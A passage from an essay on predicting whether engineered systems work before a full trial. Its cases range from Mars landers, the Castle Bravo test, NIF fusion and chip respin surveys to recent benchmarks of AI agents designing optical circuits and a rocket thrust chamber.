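Calculation and flight testing can also miss the same design fault. Boeing had estimated that a battery on the 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 the batteries of two aircraft failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours. If the true rate was about one failure in 26,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in the 4,645 flight hours before certification was about 84%. More flight tests would have been an expensive way to find the fault. Boeing had driven a nail into a single cell to see what a short circuit would do, and the damage had not spread. A better designer might have doubted that this was the worst case and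 forced a cell to overheat inside a complete battery, installed as on the aircraft.

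## Machines built without a full trial

An airliner flies for hundreds of hours before it carries a paying passenger. Some machines get no such trial, because nothing on Earth resembles the place where they will work, or because a trial would use up the only copy. Their designers test what parts they can and predict the rest. A few of these predictions were very accurate, but others were wrong by a factor of two or more, even though leading physicists had made them.

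### Buildings and bridges

Ordinary buildings are the most common one-shot designs. An engineer designs an office block, a contractor builds it, and tenants move in without anyone first loading it until it breaks. Design errors very rarely cause a collapse, although the engineer doesn't know exactly how much load each floor will carry or how strong each batch of concrete will be.

Building codes cover this ignorance with margin. Under the usual US rules, an engineer multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, then counts on only 90% of a steel beam's bending strength. A beam that supports 100 kilonewtons of each must therefore be strong enough for

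(1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 100) / 0.9 = 311 kilonewtons

That is 1.56 times the expected 200, only slightly more than the factor of 1.5 for an airliner. But a building also has reserves that this calculation leaves out. Most floors never hold nearly as many people as the code assumes, steel is usually stronger than specified, and walls that the engineer didn't count help hold the building up. Aircraft designers remove as much of this reserve as they can.

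The factors themselves come from experience. The committees that wrote the modern codes set them largely so that new buildings would be about as safe as older ones that had stood. European rules set a target of about 1 in 14,000 for the calculated chance that a structural member of an ordinary building will fail in 50 years. Builders also run many small tests, such as drilling into the ground to find out what they are building on and crushing samples of the concrete.

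Designers had more trouble when they went beyond this experience. The Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest span in the world, collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its engineers had lengthened the span without properly recalculating the weight, an error that a careful check would have caught. They also relied on steel struts much larger than any yet tested.

London's Millennium Bridge met design codes but swayed sideways on its opening day in June 2000. Pedestrians unconsciously adjusted their steps to a slight sway, which made it worse. To design a fix, the engineers measured the effect of people walking across the finished bridge, then fitted dampers. The bridge reopened in 2002. Researchers had described the same behaviour on a Japanese footbridge in 1993, so a designer who knew that work could have foreseen the problem, though perhaps not how many walkers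 would trigger it.

### Two atomic bombs and Castle Bravo

The Los Alamos laboratory developed two kinds of atomic bomb during the Second World War and gave only one of them a full trial. Scientists exploded a plutonium device at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It was the first of its design to be detonated, and it worked as its designers expected, killing tens of thousands of people.

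Carr (2020) writes in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that Los Alamos had rigorously tested every component of the uranium bomb, and that experiments there had made its success "a mathematical certainty". According to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*, field tests with a prototype had eased earlier doubts. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* adds that there was no uranium to spare for a full test.

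Carr is the laboratory's historian and wrote knowing that the bomb had worked. A bomb with a one in ten chance of failing would probably have worked too, so the explosion doesn't prove that the scientists were right to be certain. Their different treatment of the plutonium bomb is better evidence of their confidence in the uranium bomb. The plutonium bomb was more complicated, and they used scarce plutonium to test it because they feared that a dud over Japan would give the enemy both the secret and the material. Before that test, called Trinity, they ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion, with guesses from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The official figure is 21,000 tons. The drawback of the simpler uranium design was that one bomb took nearly all the enriched uranium the country had made.

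The same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested on 1 March 1954. Its scientists expected 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6. Either way, the forecast was too low by a factor of two to three. The cause was model error. The device used a new kind of fuel, and the scientists hadn't realised how much one of its ingredients would add to the explosion.

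Castle Bravo was itself a full trial, but the mistake still caused harm because its planners had relied on the forecast to decide what was safe. Fallout spread over about 18,000 square kilometres and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. When a trial can hurt people, its planners need a decent prediction before they run it. A more intelligent designer might have questioned the assumption about the fuel and asked for laboratory measurements, which are far cheaper and safer than a nuclear explosion.

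### Two landings on Mars

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars on 5 August 2012 without a full rehearsal, because engineers can't reproduce Martian air and Martian gravity together on Earth. The rover weighed nearly 900 kilograms, about five times as much as either of the previous two, and its landing system was partly new. The capsule steered itself through the upper atmosphere, which no Mars lander had done before, and in the last seconds a hovering rocket stage called the sky crane lowered the rover on cables.

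Engineers tested parts of the Mars Science Laboratory's landing system separately. The parachute passed its qualification tests in 2009 in the world's largest wind tunnel, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Science Laboratory Parachute Qualification Testing* (2009). The tunnel could match the force on the parachute but not the supersonic speed at which it would open. The laboratory also tested the sky crane with a second rover built to stay on Earth, as its *Landing System Drop Test* (2011) shows. The difficulty of checking the whole landing affected what engineers chose to build, according to *Mars Science Laboratory entry, descent and landing system verification and validation program*. Engineers on the next rover aimed to design the landing system and its test programme together, according to *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo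 and colleagues, 2018).

To predict the whole landing, NASA ran a simulation 8,001 times, each time with different random values for 682 uncertain quantities, such as wind and air density. Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* compares the results with the actual landing. The simulation gave a 99% chance of landing inside an ellipse of 18.6 by 6.4 kilometres. Curiosity landed 2.4 kilometres from the target, closer than about three quarters of the simulated landings. The peak deceleration was 12.6 times Earth's gravity, slightly less than the average prediction and below the limit of 15.

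High in the atmosphere, the capsule slowed more sharply than in any of the 8,001 simulated landings, as if the air were about 20% denser than expected or the capsule had that much more drag. The steering corrected for it. Lower down, the capsule slowed too little, and the parachute opened 2.25 seconds late. The delay used up about 340 metres of height, but this didn't matter because NASA had chosen a low-lying landing site, which left plenty of air to slow down in.

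The most dangerous surprise came at touchdown. Gravity at the landing site was slightly weaker than the value in the rover's computer, so Curiosity landed about 0.1 metres per second slower than the intended 0.75. Way points out that an equal error in the other direction could have brought the speed to the limit of 0.85 or beyond, putting a heavy load on the wheels and suspension. NASA had a more detailed gravity model but hadn't used it in the simulation. When engineers added it after the landing, the simulated touchdowns became slower too. A better analyst could have found this problem without a physical test, and the flight succeeded partly because the error happened to slow the landing instead of speeding it up.

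The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander in October 2016. The lander was meant to prove ESA's technology for a later mission. As its parachute opened, it swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor's output stayed at its maximum for too long, so the computer calculated that the lander was almost upside down. Combined with the radar readings, this error produced an altitude below ground level. The computer then released the parachute and ran the landing rockets for three seconds instead of 30. Schiaparelli fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit Mars at about 540 kilometres per hour.

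Tolker-Nielsen, who chaired the inquiry, identifies several causes in *ExoMars 2016* (2017), most of which somebody already knew about or could have looked up. The parachute model left out a pulsing motion that NASA had seen in wind tunnel tests and earlier flights. Many of NASA's own simulations of the lander exceeded the sensor's range. ESA's engineers believed that the sensor's overload signal lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when the unit arrived. The software also did not check for impossible altitudes. A single bench test would have corrected the 15-millisecond figure. The high-altitude drop test that ESA had cancelled, though much more elaborate, would not have helped, because the lander would have fallen too slowly to show how the parachute behaves at supersonic speed.

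The inquiry thought that if the signal had really lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely and the other weaknesses would have stayed hidden. ESA's director general made the same point in *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. A successful landing is therefore weaker evidence of good prediction than it looks. Way's comparison of the measurements with the forecasts is much better evidence of how well NASA's simulation predicted the landing than Curiosity's survival is.

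### Ten years of wrong answers about fusion

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can. The can fills with X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The goal was ignition, in which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver. Livermore's previous large laser, Nova, delivered 120 kilojoules, and NIF can deliver more than 15 times as much. Designers had to rely on simulations to extrapolate from Nova to NIF. In 1997, the year construction began, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* warned that the simulation programs could not adequately calculate the whole experiment in three dimensions.

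The simulations predicted that the capsules would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially, but the capsules did neither. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside reviewers that July. The capsules had reached a tenth of the value they needed on the team's own index of progress. Less X-ray energy was reaching the capsule than expected, and the capsule's shell was mixing into the fuel at lower speeds than the programs predicted. Modellers had to adjust the X-rays by as much as 60% to make a simulation match the measured motion of a capsule. The reviewers said that such errors made the programs of limited use even for choosing the next experiment, and they correctly rated ignition that year "highly unlikely".

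Even when researchers simulated the experiments afterwards, using the actual laser pulses and capsules, the calculated energy was still three to ten times too high, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2015). An official quoted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* admitted that the facility would have achieved ignition by then if its simulation programs had been accurate. A 2016 government review, reported by the American Institute of Physics, concluded that the programs were missing necessary physics.

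One of the missing effects came from the thin membrane that holds the capsule in place, which scarred the capsule as it collapsed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025) reports that scientists had worried about the membrane before NIF opened, but in 2007 their computers were too slow to simulate it in enough detail. By 2014 the computers were fast enough, and after designers changed how the membrane touched the capsule, experiments showed the improvement that the simulation had predicted. More computing power would have exposed this fault earlier, but it is less clear that it would have exposed the others, because researchers knew which effects to add partly from measuring them in experiments.

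Ignition came on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. By then the forecasters had changed their method. In *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) describe training a neural network on about 30,000 simulations to stand in for the slow program. They used it to infer the hidden faults in earlier shots, such as lopsided compression, from the measurements of those shots. Then they assumed that the next shot would have faults of the same typical size and calculated the range of likely results for the new design.

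This gave a 48% chance of ignition, against 7% for the previous year's design. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* also gives a figure of around 50%, and says the team predicted it a week before the shot. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance at more than 70%. A single success is compatible with either figure, so the gap between them matters less than it seems. The forecasters correctly predicted the jump from 7%, and Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots of the same design also agreed with their predictions.

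The forecasters had to extrapolate much less than NIF's original designers did. The new design used about 8% more laser energy than the old one and a slightly thicker capsule, and the forecasters could calibrate against several recent shots. Even now, shots with the same design give different results. In April 2025 NIF produced 8.6 megajoules with an improved design that had earlier given 5. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy.

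### A racing car without a wind tunnel

In 2010 Virgin Racing, a new Formula One team, entered a car that its technical director, Nick Wirth, had designed with computational fluid dynamics and no wind tunnel. The team wanted to save money, and Wirth argued that the tunnel had become unnecessary. The car scored no points, and Virgin came last in the championship. After its 2011 car was also slow, the team parted with Wirth and arranged to use McLaren's wind tunnel.

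Virgin's car is poor evidence that simulation can't replace a wind tunnel, though people often cite it as proof. Virgin spent a fraction of what the leading teams did. The two other teams that were new that year also scored no points, even though one of them, Lotus, used a wind tunnel. In qualifying for the first race, Virgin's faster car was about five seconds a lap slower than the leaders but a tenth of a second quicker than the faster Lotus. Virgin later used a wind tunnel too, but the team, by then called Marussia, didn't score its first points until 2014.

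Many of the car's worst troubles had little to do with airflow. Its hydraulics kept failing. Refuelling was banned that season for the first time in many years, and the fuel tank was too small to guarantee that the car could finish some races at full speed, so the team had to build a new chassis with a bigger tank. A simple calculation could have caught that mistake. Wirth says his company had already designed a sports car, the Acura ARX-02a, without a wind tunnel. That car won its class of the American Le Mans Series in 2009, and far fewer people mention it, though it had few rivals and so isn't strong evidence for simulation.

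### First flights of new rockets

A rocket company can fire its engines on a stand and shake its electronics in a laboratory, but the first launch is usually the first trial of the whole rocket. From 2023 to 2025, 16 new rockets from companies and civil space agencies made their first attempt to reach orbit or, in Starship's case, a path just short of it, and eight succeeded. The count excludes upgraded versions of older rockets.

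| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker had reached orbit before | Vulcan, Ariane 6, Long March 12, Long March 12A, Zhuque-3 | H3, Starship |
| Maker's first orbital rocket | Tianlong-2, Gravity-1, New Glenn | RS1, Terran 1, Kairos, Spectrum, Eris, Hanbit-Nano |

Experienced makers succeeded five times out of seven, and newcomers three times out of nine. Engineers may learn things from flying that they don't learn on the ground, but with so few rockets the difference could easily be chance. The overall success rate was 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

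Some of the faults were in parts that are hard to test realistically. A rocket's upper stage has to start its engine in a near vacuum after several minutes of vibration. The upper stages of both H3 and Terran 1 failed to fire properly. Rockets also have little margin, because extra weight reduces the payload.

When a first flight fails, the designers may not have expected it to succeed. Before Starship's launch in April 2023, SpaceX said that clearing the launch pad would be a good result. The company builds rockets quickly and would rather find some mistakes in flight than spend years looking for them on paper. Thomke's engineers made a similar choice with their programmable chips. A more cautious company with the same knowledge might have flown later and succeeded more often.

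NASA put two astronauts on the Space Shuttle's first orbital flight in 1981, with no uncrewed orbital test beforehand. The flight succeeded, but during re-entry the nose tended to rise more than wind tunnel data had suggested. A flap at the tail had to deflect about 16 degrees to hold the nose down, roughly twice the prediction. The flap could move further than that, so the margin covered the error.

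### What separated the successes

The clearest difference is that engineers understood how a steel beam bends and how a capsule falls through thin air much better than they understood the fuel in Castle Bravo or the inside of a NIF fuel capsule. NIF's 192-beam laser is enormously complicated, but Livermore understood the optics and had built a prototype of a beam first. The laser worked, and one of Crandall's reviewers praised its start-up for an "unprecedented level of quality and accomplishment". The fuel capsule has far fewer parts and didn't work, so the number of parts in a machine is a bad guide to whether it will work first time.

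Margin helps only if the designer knows which direction is safe. A beam can be stronger than necessary without harming anyone, and Curiosity could safely lose some height. But the danger in Castle Bravo was that it would release more energy than expected, and a NIF capsule had to reach extreme conditions with little margin. Schiaparelli's engineers had some margin on the rotation rate, and one of their simulations had already exceeded 150 degrees per second, but they didn't ask what would happen if the real motion went beyond the sensor's range.

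Nearly every project ran component tests, so having run them does little to distinguish the groups. The tests were most useful when they reproduced the conditions the part would meet. A detailed model of Curiosity's landing radar, based on field tests on Earth, correctly predicted that the radar would detect the ground earlier than a deliberately cautious model suggested. Schiaparelli's rotation sensor was working properly, but nobody had tested how it behaved when overloaded.

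Distance from earlier designs also seems to matter a lot. An office block is a slight variation on thousands of others, and the fusion forecast succeeded for a small step but not for a fifteenfold one. The uranium bomb doesn't fit this pattern well, since no one had built a bomb like it before, but its designers compensated with a simple design, experiments on the parts and a lot of uranium. The four advantages also tend to occur together. An ordinary building has mature physics, margin, tested materials and many predecessors, so its success doesn't show which of them a designer could do without.

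Famous cases are not a fair sample. People remember the uranium bomb because it worked and Castle Bravo because its forecast was so wrong, while thousands of roughly correct predictions never made the news. Hindsight also makes it easy to say that a failed design was too big a step. It is fairer to decide which machines to count before knowing how they did. Counted that way, NASA has landed safely on Mars in nine of ten attempts, excluding two small probes lost in 1999 along with its only failed lander, but most of those landers were based heavily on earlier ones. A similar count for rockets gives a success rate of only one in two, although the engineers had more than 60 years of other people's launches to learn from.

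## What chip designers report about first-time success

Famous machines are a biased sample, but surveys of engineers can also cover ordinary projects. The chip industry has had such a survey since the early 2000s. In 2026, only 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips said that the first manufactured version needed no redesign. That is surprisingly low given that chip designers can simulate much more of their product than aircraft designers can, and that the expense of a failed build gives them a strong reason to avoid one.

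### How much designers can check before manufacture

Engineers describe a digital chip in code that sets out what each part does at every tick of the chip's clock. Software converts the code into a layout of transistors and wires. Engineers then hand the layout over to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, to print it on silicon. Each manufactured version is called a spin, and a respin is a later version that corrects something. First-silicon success means the first version goes into production without a respin.

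Digital logic is unusually easy to predict by calculation. Every signal stands for either 0 or 1, so small voltage errors don't grow. The factory also gives designers reliable models of its transistors, based on thorough measurements.

The main difficulty is the number of cases to check. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 10^22 years. A formal proof covers all the pairs at once. A program can quickly produce one for an adder, but proofs are much harder for a complete processor and its software.

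For whole chips, engineers mostly run the design and look for errors. Siemens (2026) says that it and Nvidia ran trillions of clock cycles of a design within days, before the chip itself had been made. They loaded the design into programmable chips, which amounts to building a prototype of the logic. But even ten trillion cycles equal less than three hours of use for a finished chip running at a billion cycles per second.

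A mask set for a 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Its author Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist behind the survey, adds that a company can lose a whole product cycle to a single respin. A fault that reaches customers can be worse. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to get some divisions slightly wrong because entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel's engineers had all the facts they needed to avoid the mistake, which led to a recall that cost the company $475 million.

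Designers who use programmable chips can correct mistakes much more cheaply, and they seem to accept more of them, as in Thomke's study. According to Siemens, 98% of those who answered in the 2026 survey reported at least one significant bug that escaped into production.

### The survey and its weaknesses

Siemens, which sells chip design software, commissions the survey from the Wilson Research Group. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on programmable ones. One survey question is how many spins a project required before production. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the wording of recurring questions has not changed since 2007.

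The figures below come from Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* for the rounds up to 2020, *Part 12* for 2022, and *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* for the last two rounds.

| Survey round | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | 30–33% |
| 2018 | 26% |
| 2020 | 30–33% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

If everyone working on custom chips answered the question, 5% is 16 people. Sampling error alone would put the true share between about 3% and 8%, so chance probably doesn't explain the fall from 14.4%. Siemens says the overwhelming majority of respondents reported multiple spins.

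Changes in who answered the survey could explain more of the decline. Up to 2022, Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including the members of its own training site. It now says that from 2024 it used a company that supplies survey participants, and it warns against comparing exact figures across that change. At the time, however, Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* described the 2024 sample as a random draw from several industry lists that left out its sales team's customers. The 2024 and 2026 rounds are easier to compare with each other, but many participants skipped some questions in 2024, and the 2026 round included more people working on processors and AI accelerators.

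Several participants may also have described the same chip. According to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, participants reported on their most important current design, which is probably harder than average.

Engineers may respin a chip to fix a minor fault by moving a few wires, or to add a feature that a customer requested, so a respin doesn't always mean that the first chip failed. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another design software company, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. These companies use their early versions as prototypes.

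Siemens has an interest in a low figure, because it helps to sell verification tools. Foster ends the article on system companies by recommending such a tool. But Siemens also sold these tools when the figure was 30%, so its interest doesn't easily explain the fall. Participants also reported more delays, with 75% of projects behind schedule in 2024, compared with about two thirds in earlier rounds.

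The 5% figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a failure rate for chip design, though first-time success has probably fallen. The older figures are steadier, and even by those, roughly 70% of custom chip projects needed at least one respin.

### Which faults needed hardware to find

Logic and functional errors are the leading cause of respins. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the top five causes in 2022 as logic, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). Siemens traced the logic errors mainly to design mistakes, and said engineers also often complain about changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications.

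Greater intelligence should save the most respins by catching pure logic errors, which are visible in the code. It helps less with a wrong specification, because somebody has to find out what the customer needs.

Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as those from a sensor or a radio, are harder to calculate because they depend on exact voltages, stray electrical effects in the wiring and small differences between transistors. In 2020, engineers cited the tuning of analog circuits in 41% of respins, almost twice as often as in 2018 (Dempsey, 2020, *Analog surges as cause of IC respins*). Foster checked whether the newest manufacturing processes were to blame and found that only about 16% of the cases in 2022 involved them. Nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed a respin for analog reasons, so these faults are common even in small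 chips.

The mix of causes has since broadened. Clarke, in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*, reported that logic errors were steady or declining in 2024, while faults in yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. The 2026 respondents also blamed firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can fail even when every block of its chip passes its tests and proofs, because the fault lies in how the blocks work together with the software.

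An AI that could consider the whole chip and its software together might catch many such faults from the design alone, like the earthing mistake in the diesel engine. But it can't check a chip against software that nobody has written yet. AI chips are especially prone to this problem because AI software changes faster than hardware.

### Better designers and harder chips

Chip designers succeed on the first try less often than they did in 2010, even though their tools are much better. One explanation is that companies use the better tools to attempt harder chips.

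Suppose a chip has 100 features, each with a 1% chance of a fault that forces a respin. The chance of first-silicon success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If better tools halve the risk per feature to 0.5%, the chance for the same chip rises to 61%.

But the company may prefer a chip with more features. If each fault requires a $30 million respin, each feature adds $150,000 to the expected cost, down from $300,000, so features worth $200,000 each are now worth including. If there are 200 of them, the new chip has 300 features, and its chance of working first time is 0.995^300, or about 22%, down from 37% even though the designers make half as many mistakes per feature.

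The long period at around 30% fits this explanation. Siemens took it as a sign that engineers' ability to check designs was rising along with complexity. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 3 billion transistors in 2010, and its 2024 Blackwell processor had 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon. By the earlier formula, a fall in first-time success from 30% to 5% means that the average number of serious mistakes per design rose by a factor of 2.5, from 1.2 to 3.0, on chips that may have dozens of times as many transistors. Transistor count is a crude measure of complexity because designers copy many blocks, but the number of mistakes for a given amount of complexity has probably fallen a lot.

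First-silicon success depends on more than a chip's complexity. In the 2014 survey, small designs achieved it less often than larger ones. Foster (2015) noted that teams working on small chips had fewer verification engineers per designer and were less likely to use the best methods, which may have outweighed the advantage of a simpler chip.

Rising ambition also explains the years of steady first-time success better than the recent fall, which suggests that designs have become more ambitious faster than engineers' abilities have improved, or that companies now take less care over each chip. Brian Bailey argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* that AI has created demand for much more computing power without any breakthrough in how engineers develop or check chips, though he acknowledges that the survey does not identify a cause. Matt Graham of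 Cadence, which also sells design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Foster adds that carmakers and cloud computing companies have started designing their own chips with little experience.

None of these changes would show that skilled designers had become worse at predicting what a chip will do. The number of respins is therefore a poor measure of ability, like the number of prototypes in Thomke's study. A fairer measure would be how often today's engineers could get a 2010 chip right the first time. A superintelligent designer might almost always succeed at that and still need respins if its customers kept asking for chips at the limit of what it could predict.

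### Chips designed by AI

In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants had moved beyond trials in using AI for verification, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work. First-silicon success still fell, which is weak evidence against AI's usefulness because Siemens also counted older machine-learning methods as AI, and engineers probably designed many of the chips before today's AI agents existed.

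A chip designed by a program has worked once manufactured. In 2021, Chinese researchers sent a factory the design for a simple processor, which their program had worked out from examples of inputs and outputs. The chip ran the Linux operating system at about the speed of an Intel chip from 1991.

The AI designs of 2026 are much more ambitious, but most of them exist only in software or on programmable chips. In August, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced the design and its tests in under two weeks. Architect Labs says that the first version it moved from simulation to a programmable chip had no bugs. This is good evidence that an AI can get complicated logic right, but it doesn't test for analog, power or manufacturing faults. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests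 AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The company had not yet manufactured the chip, so its claim of 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia product is a projection.

AI agents also designed Frostbite, a processor with an unusual architecture. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor core in tests before manufacture. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), humans chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, so most of the gain carried over to programs the agents had not used for tuning.

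AI agents can now also attempt the analog circuits that cause so many respins. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes how general-purpose agents took three standard circuits, including an analog-to-digital converter, from a written specification to a finished layout. The layouts passed simulations that included the stray effects of the wiring, but those simulations could still contain model errors that only a manufactured chip would reveal.

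Beginners can get quite far with such help. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students working in eight groups each produced a simple graphics chip design ready for manufacture within 90 minutes. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) reports on a university-level competition in which eleven designs, including an encryption circuit, passed the final checks before manufacture. But mentors and professional engineers finished nine of them, and the paper denies that the AI had designed a correct chip on its own.

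The most advanced example in manufactured silicon is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, an experienced chip company. OpenAI says its models sped up the work, which took nine months from initial design to tape-out. By June 2026 the chip was running AI workloads in the laboratory at its target speed and power, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). People and AI designed it together, so it doesn't show what an AI could do alone. A chip that performs well in the laboratory can still need a respin before production, so Jalapeño will count as a first-silicon success only if the companies deploy this first version in data centres unchanged.

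## How AI designers have done in simulation and in hardware

Most AI-designed chips and other machines exist only in software. A simulated trial takes few resources and can show whether an AI finds a design that satisfies the simulator's equations, but it can't reveal errors in the simulator because nobody compares it with a real device. Fewer trials have ended with an engine on a test stand, and those are harder to interpret because people did much of the work.

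### Optical devices in a simulator

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent on 26 tasks, all involving devices that guide light on a chip. In ten tasks, the agent received a published paper and had to reproduce its device. In the other 16, it received only a specification. One specification called for a circuit that sends four wavelengths of light to four separate outputs. Tiny rings pick out the wavelengths and electric heaters tune the rings, but each heater also warms neighbouring rings, so improving one channel can make another worse.

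The agents had two hours per task. On the open-ended tasks they could also submit up to 40 trial designs to a simulator, which reported faults and performance. The researchers then rebuilt and graded the final design. A design was valid if it obeyed the rules on manufacture, wiring, temperature and so on, which meant up to 51 checks. It passed if it was valid and also came within 5% of every performance target. Each valid design also got a score:

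score = 1 / (1 + J/c)

J adds up the design's shortcomings, such as lost light and, in some tasks, the space and power it uses. The constant c is a reference value for the task. A design with J equal to c scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and an invalid one scores 0.

| Model | Valid designs (of 16 open-ended tasks) | Passes (of 16) | Passes on published devices (of 10) | Average score, all tasks |
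|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

The best pass rate was 5 in 26, or 19.2%. This figure probably understates the ability of the strongest models. GLM 5.3 Flash produced only three valid designs on the open-ended tasks and one passed, whereas GPT-6 Astra produced 16 and only two passed. Experts had made a valid design for each open-ended task, but they did not have to show that any design could meet all the performance targets, so some targets may be impossible for anyone to meet. One filter has about a dozen targets, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each would meet all 12 only 28% of the time (0.9^12).

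The published devices are a fairer test, because their targets come from results that other designers reported. The best agents passed three in ten of these devices. Momeni and colleagues give no results for human engineers working under the same time limit, so it is hard to say how poor that is. Most of the results also come from single runs. Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.13 on the four-wavelength circuit, and 0.80 when the researchers ran it with different agent software.

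GPT-6 Astra used about 25 trial evaluations per task. On the open-ended tasks, the simulator found faults in 148 of its trial designs, about nine per task, before the agent produced 16 valid ones. So even the best agent relied heavily on trial and error, though only in simulation. It had little reason to limit its trials, since running the model cost about $37 per task and failed trials damaged no hardware.

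Gemini 4 Argon used fewer than eight evaluations per task and did much worse. Another AI reviewed 14 of its open-ended runs for the researchers and judged that half lacked adequate checks. In one run, GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error and calculated the correction, but then continued with the uncorrected values. A more capable AI designer should make fewer such mistakes.

The researchers tried a larger budget only with GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the weakest models. With four hours and 60 evaluations instead of two hours and 40 evaluations, it produced six valid designs instead of three, and its average score on the open-ended tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.15. It used only 21 evaluations per task on average, so a shortage of evaluations wasn't its main problem. GPT-6 Astra used almost all of its two hours, and more time might have helped it, although its gains were slowing. Its average score on the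 open-ended tasks was 0.47 after 20 evaluations and 0.51 at the end.

An earlier benchmark gives stronger evidence that feedback helps. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures and robotics. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34%. On a subset of 71 tasks, it reached almost 60% after ten rounds of seeing the simulation results and trying again. Most failures involved missing engineering knowledge or a broken constraint, and fewer than a tenth involved arithmetic.

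No model in that study solved any of the analog chip tasks, even after ten rounds. A year later, agents were producing analog layouts that passed simulation. GPT-6 Astra's average score on PhysDesignBench was twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Figures for what AI designers can do may be out of date within months, and those from 2025 already are.

### A simulated rocket chamber

*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) describes an AI agent that designs the thrust chamber of a rocket engine, where the propellants burn and the exhaust accelerates. The agent runs existing engineering programs and decides what to do with their results. In its main trial, it designed one small chamber that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen to produce 500 newtons of thrust. The kerosene first flows through channels in the chamber wall to cool it.

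The agent started with the mixture of fuel and oxygen that gives the most thrust for a given flow of propellant. It tried 74 cooling designs at that mixture, and none met all the limits on temperature, pressure loss, strength and manufacture. An engineer had agreed beforehand that the agent could use more fuel and less oxygen in that case. At 1.09 kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of fuel, 8 of 70 cooling designs met all the limits.

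Next, the agent compared two layouts for the injectors, which spray the propellants into the chamber. In the five-injector layout, the oxygen flow through one injector differed from the average by 6.5%, above the 5% limit, so the agent rejected that layout. The four-injector layout stayed within 3.1% and passed the remaining checks. Its calculated thrust was 472 newtons, 5.7% below the target but within the 10% the researchers allowed.

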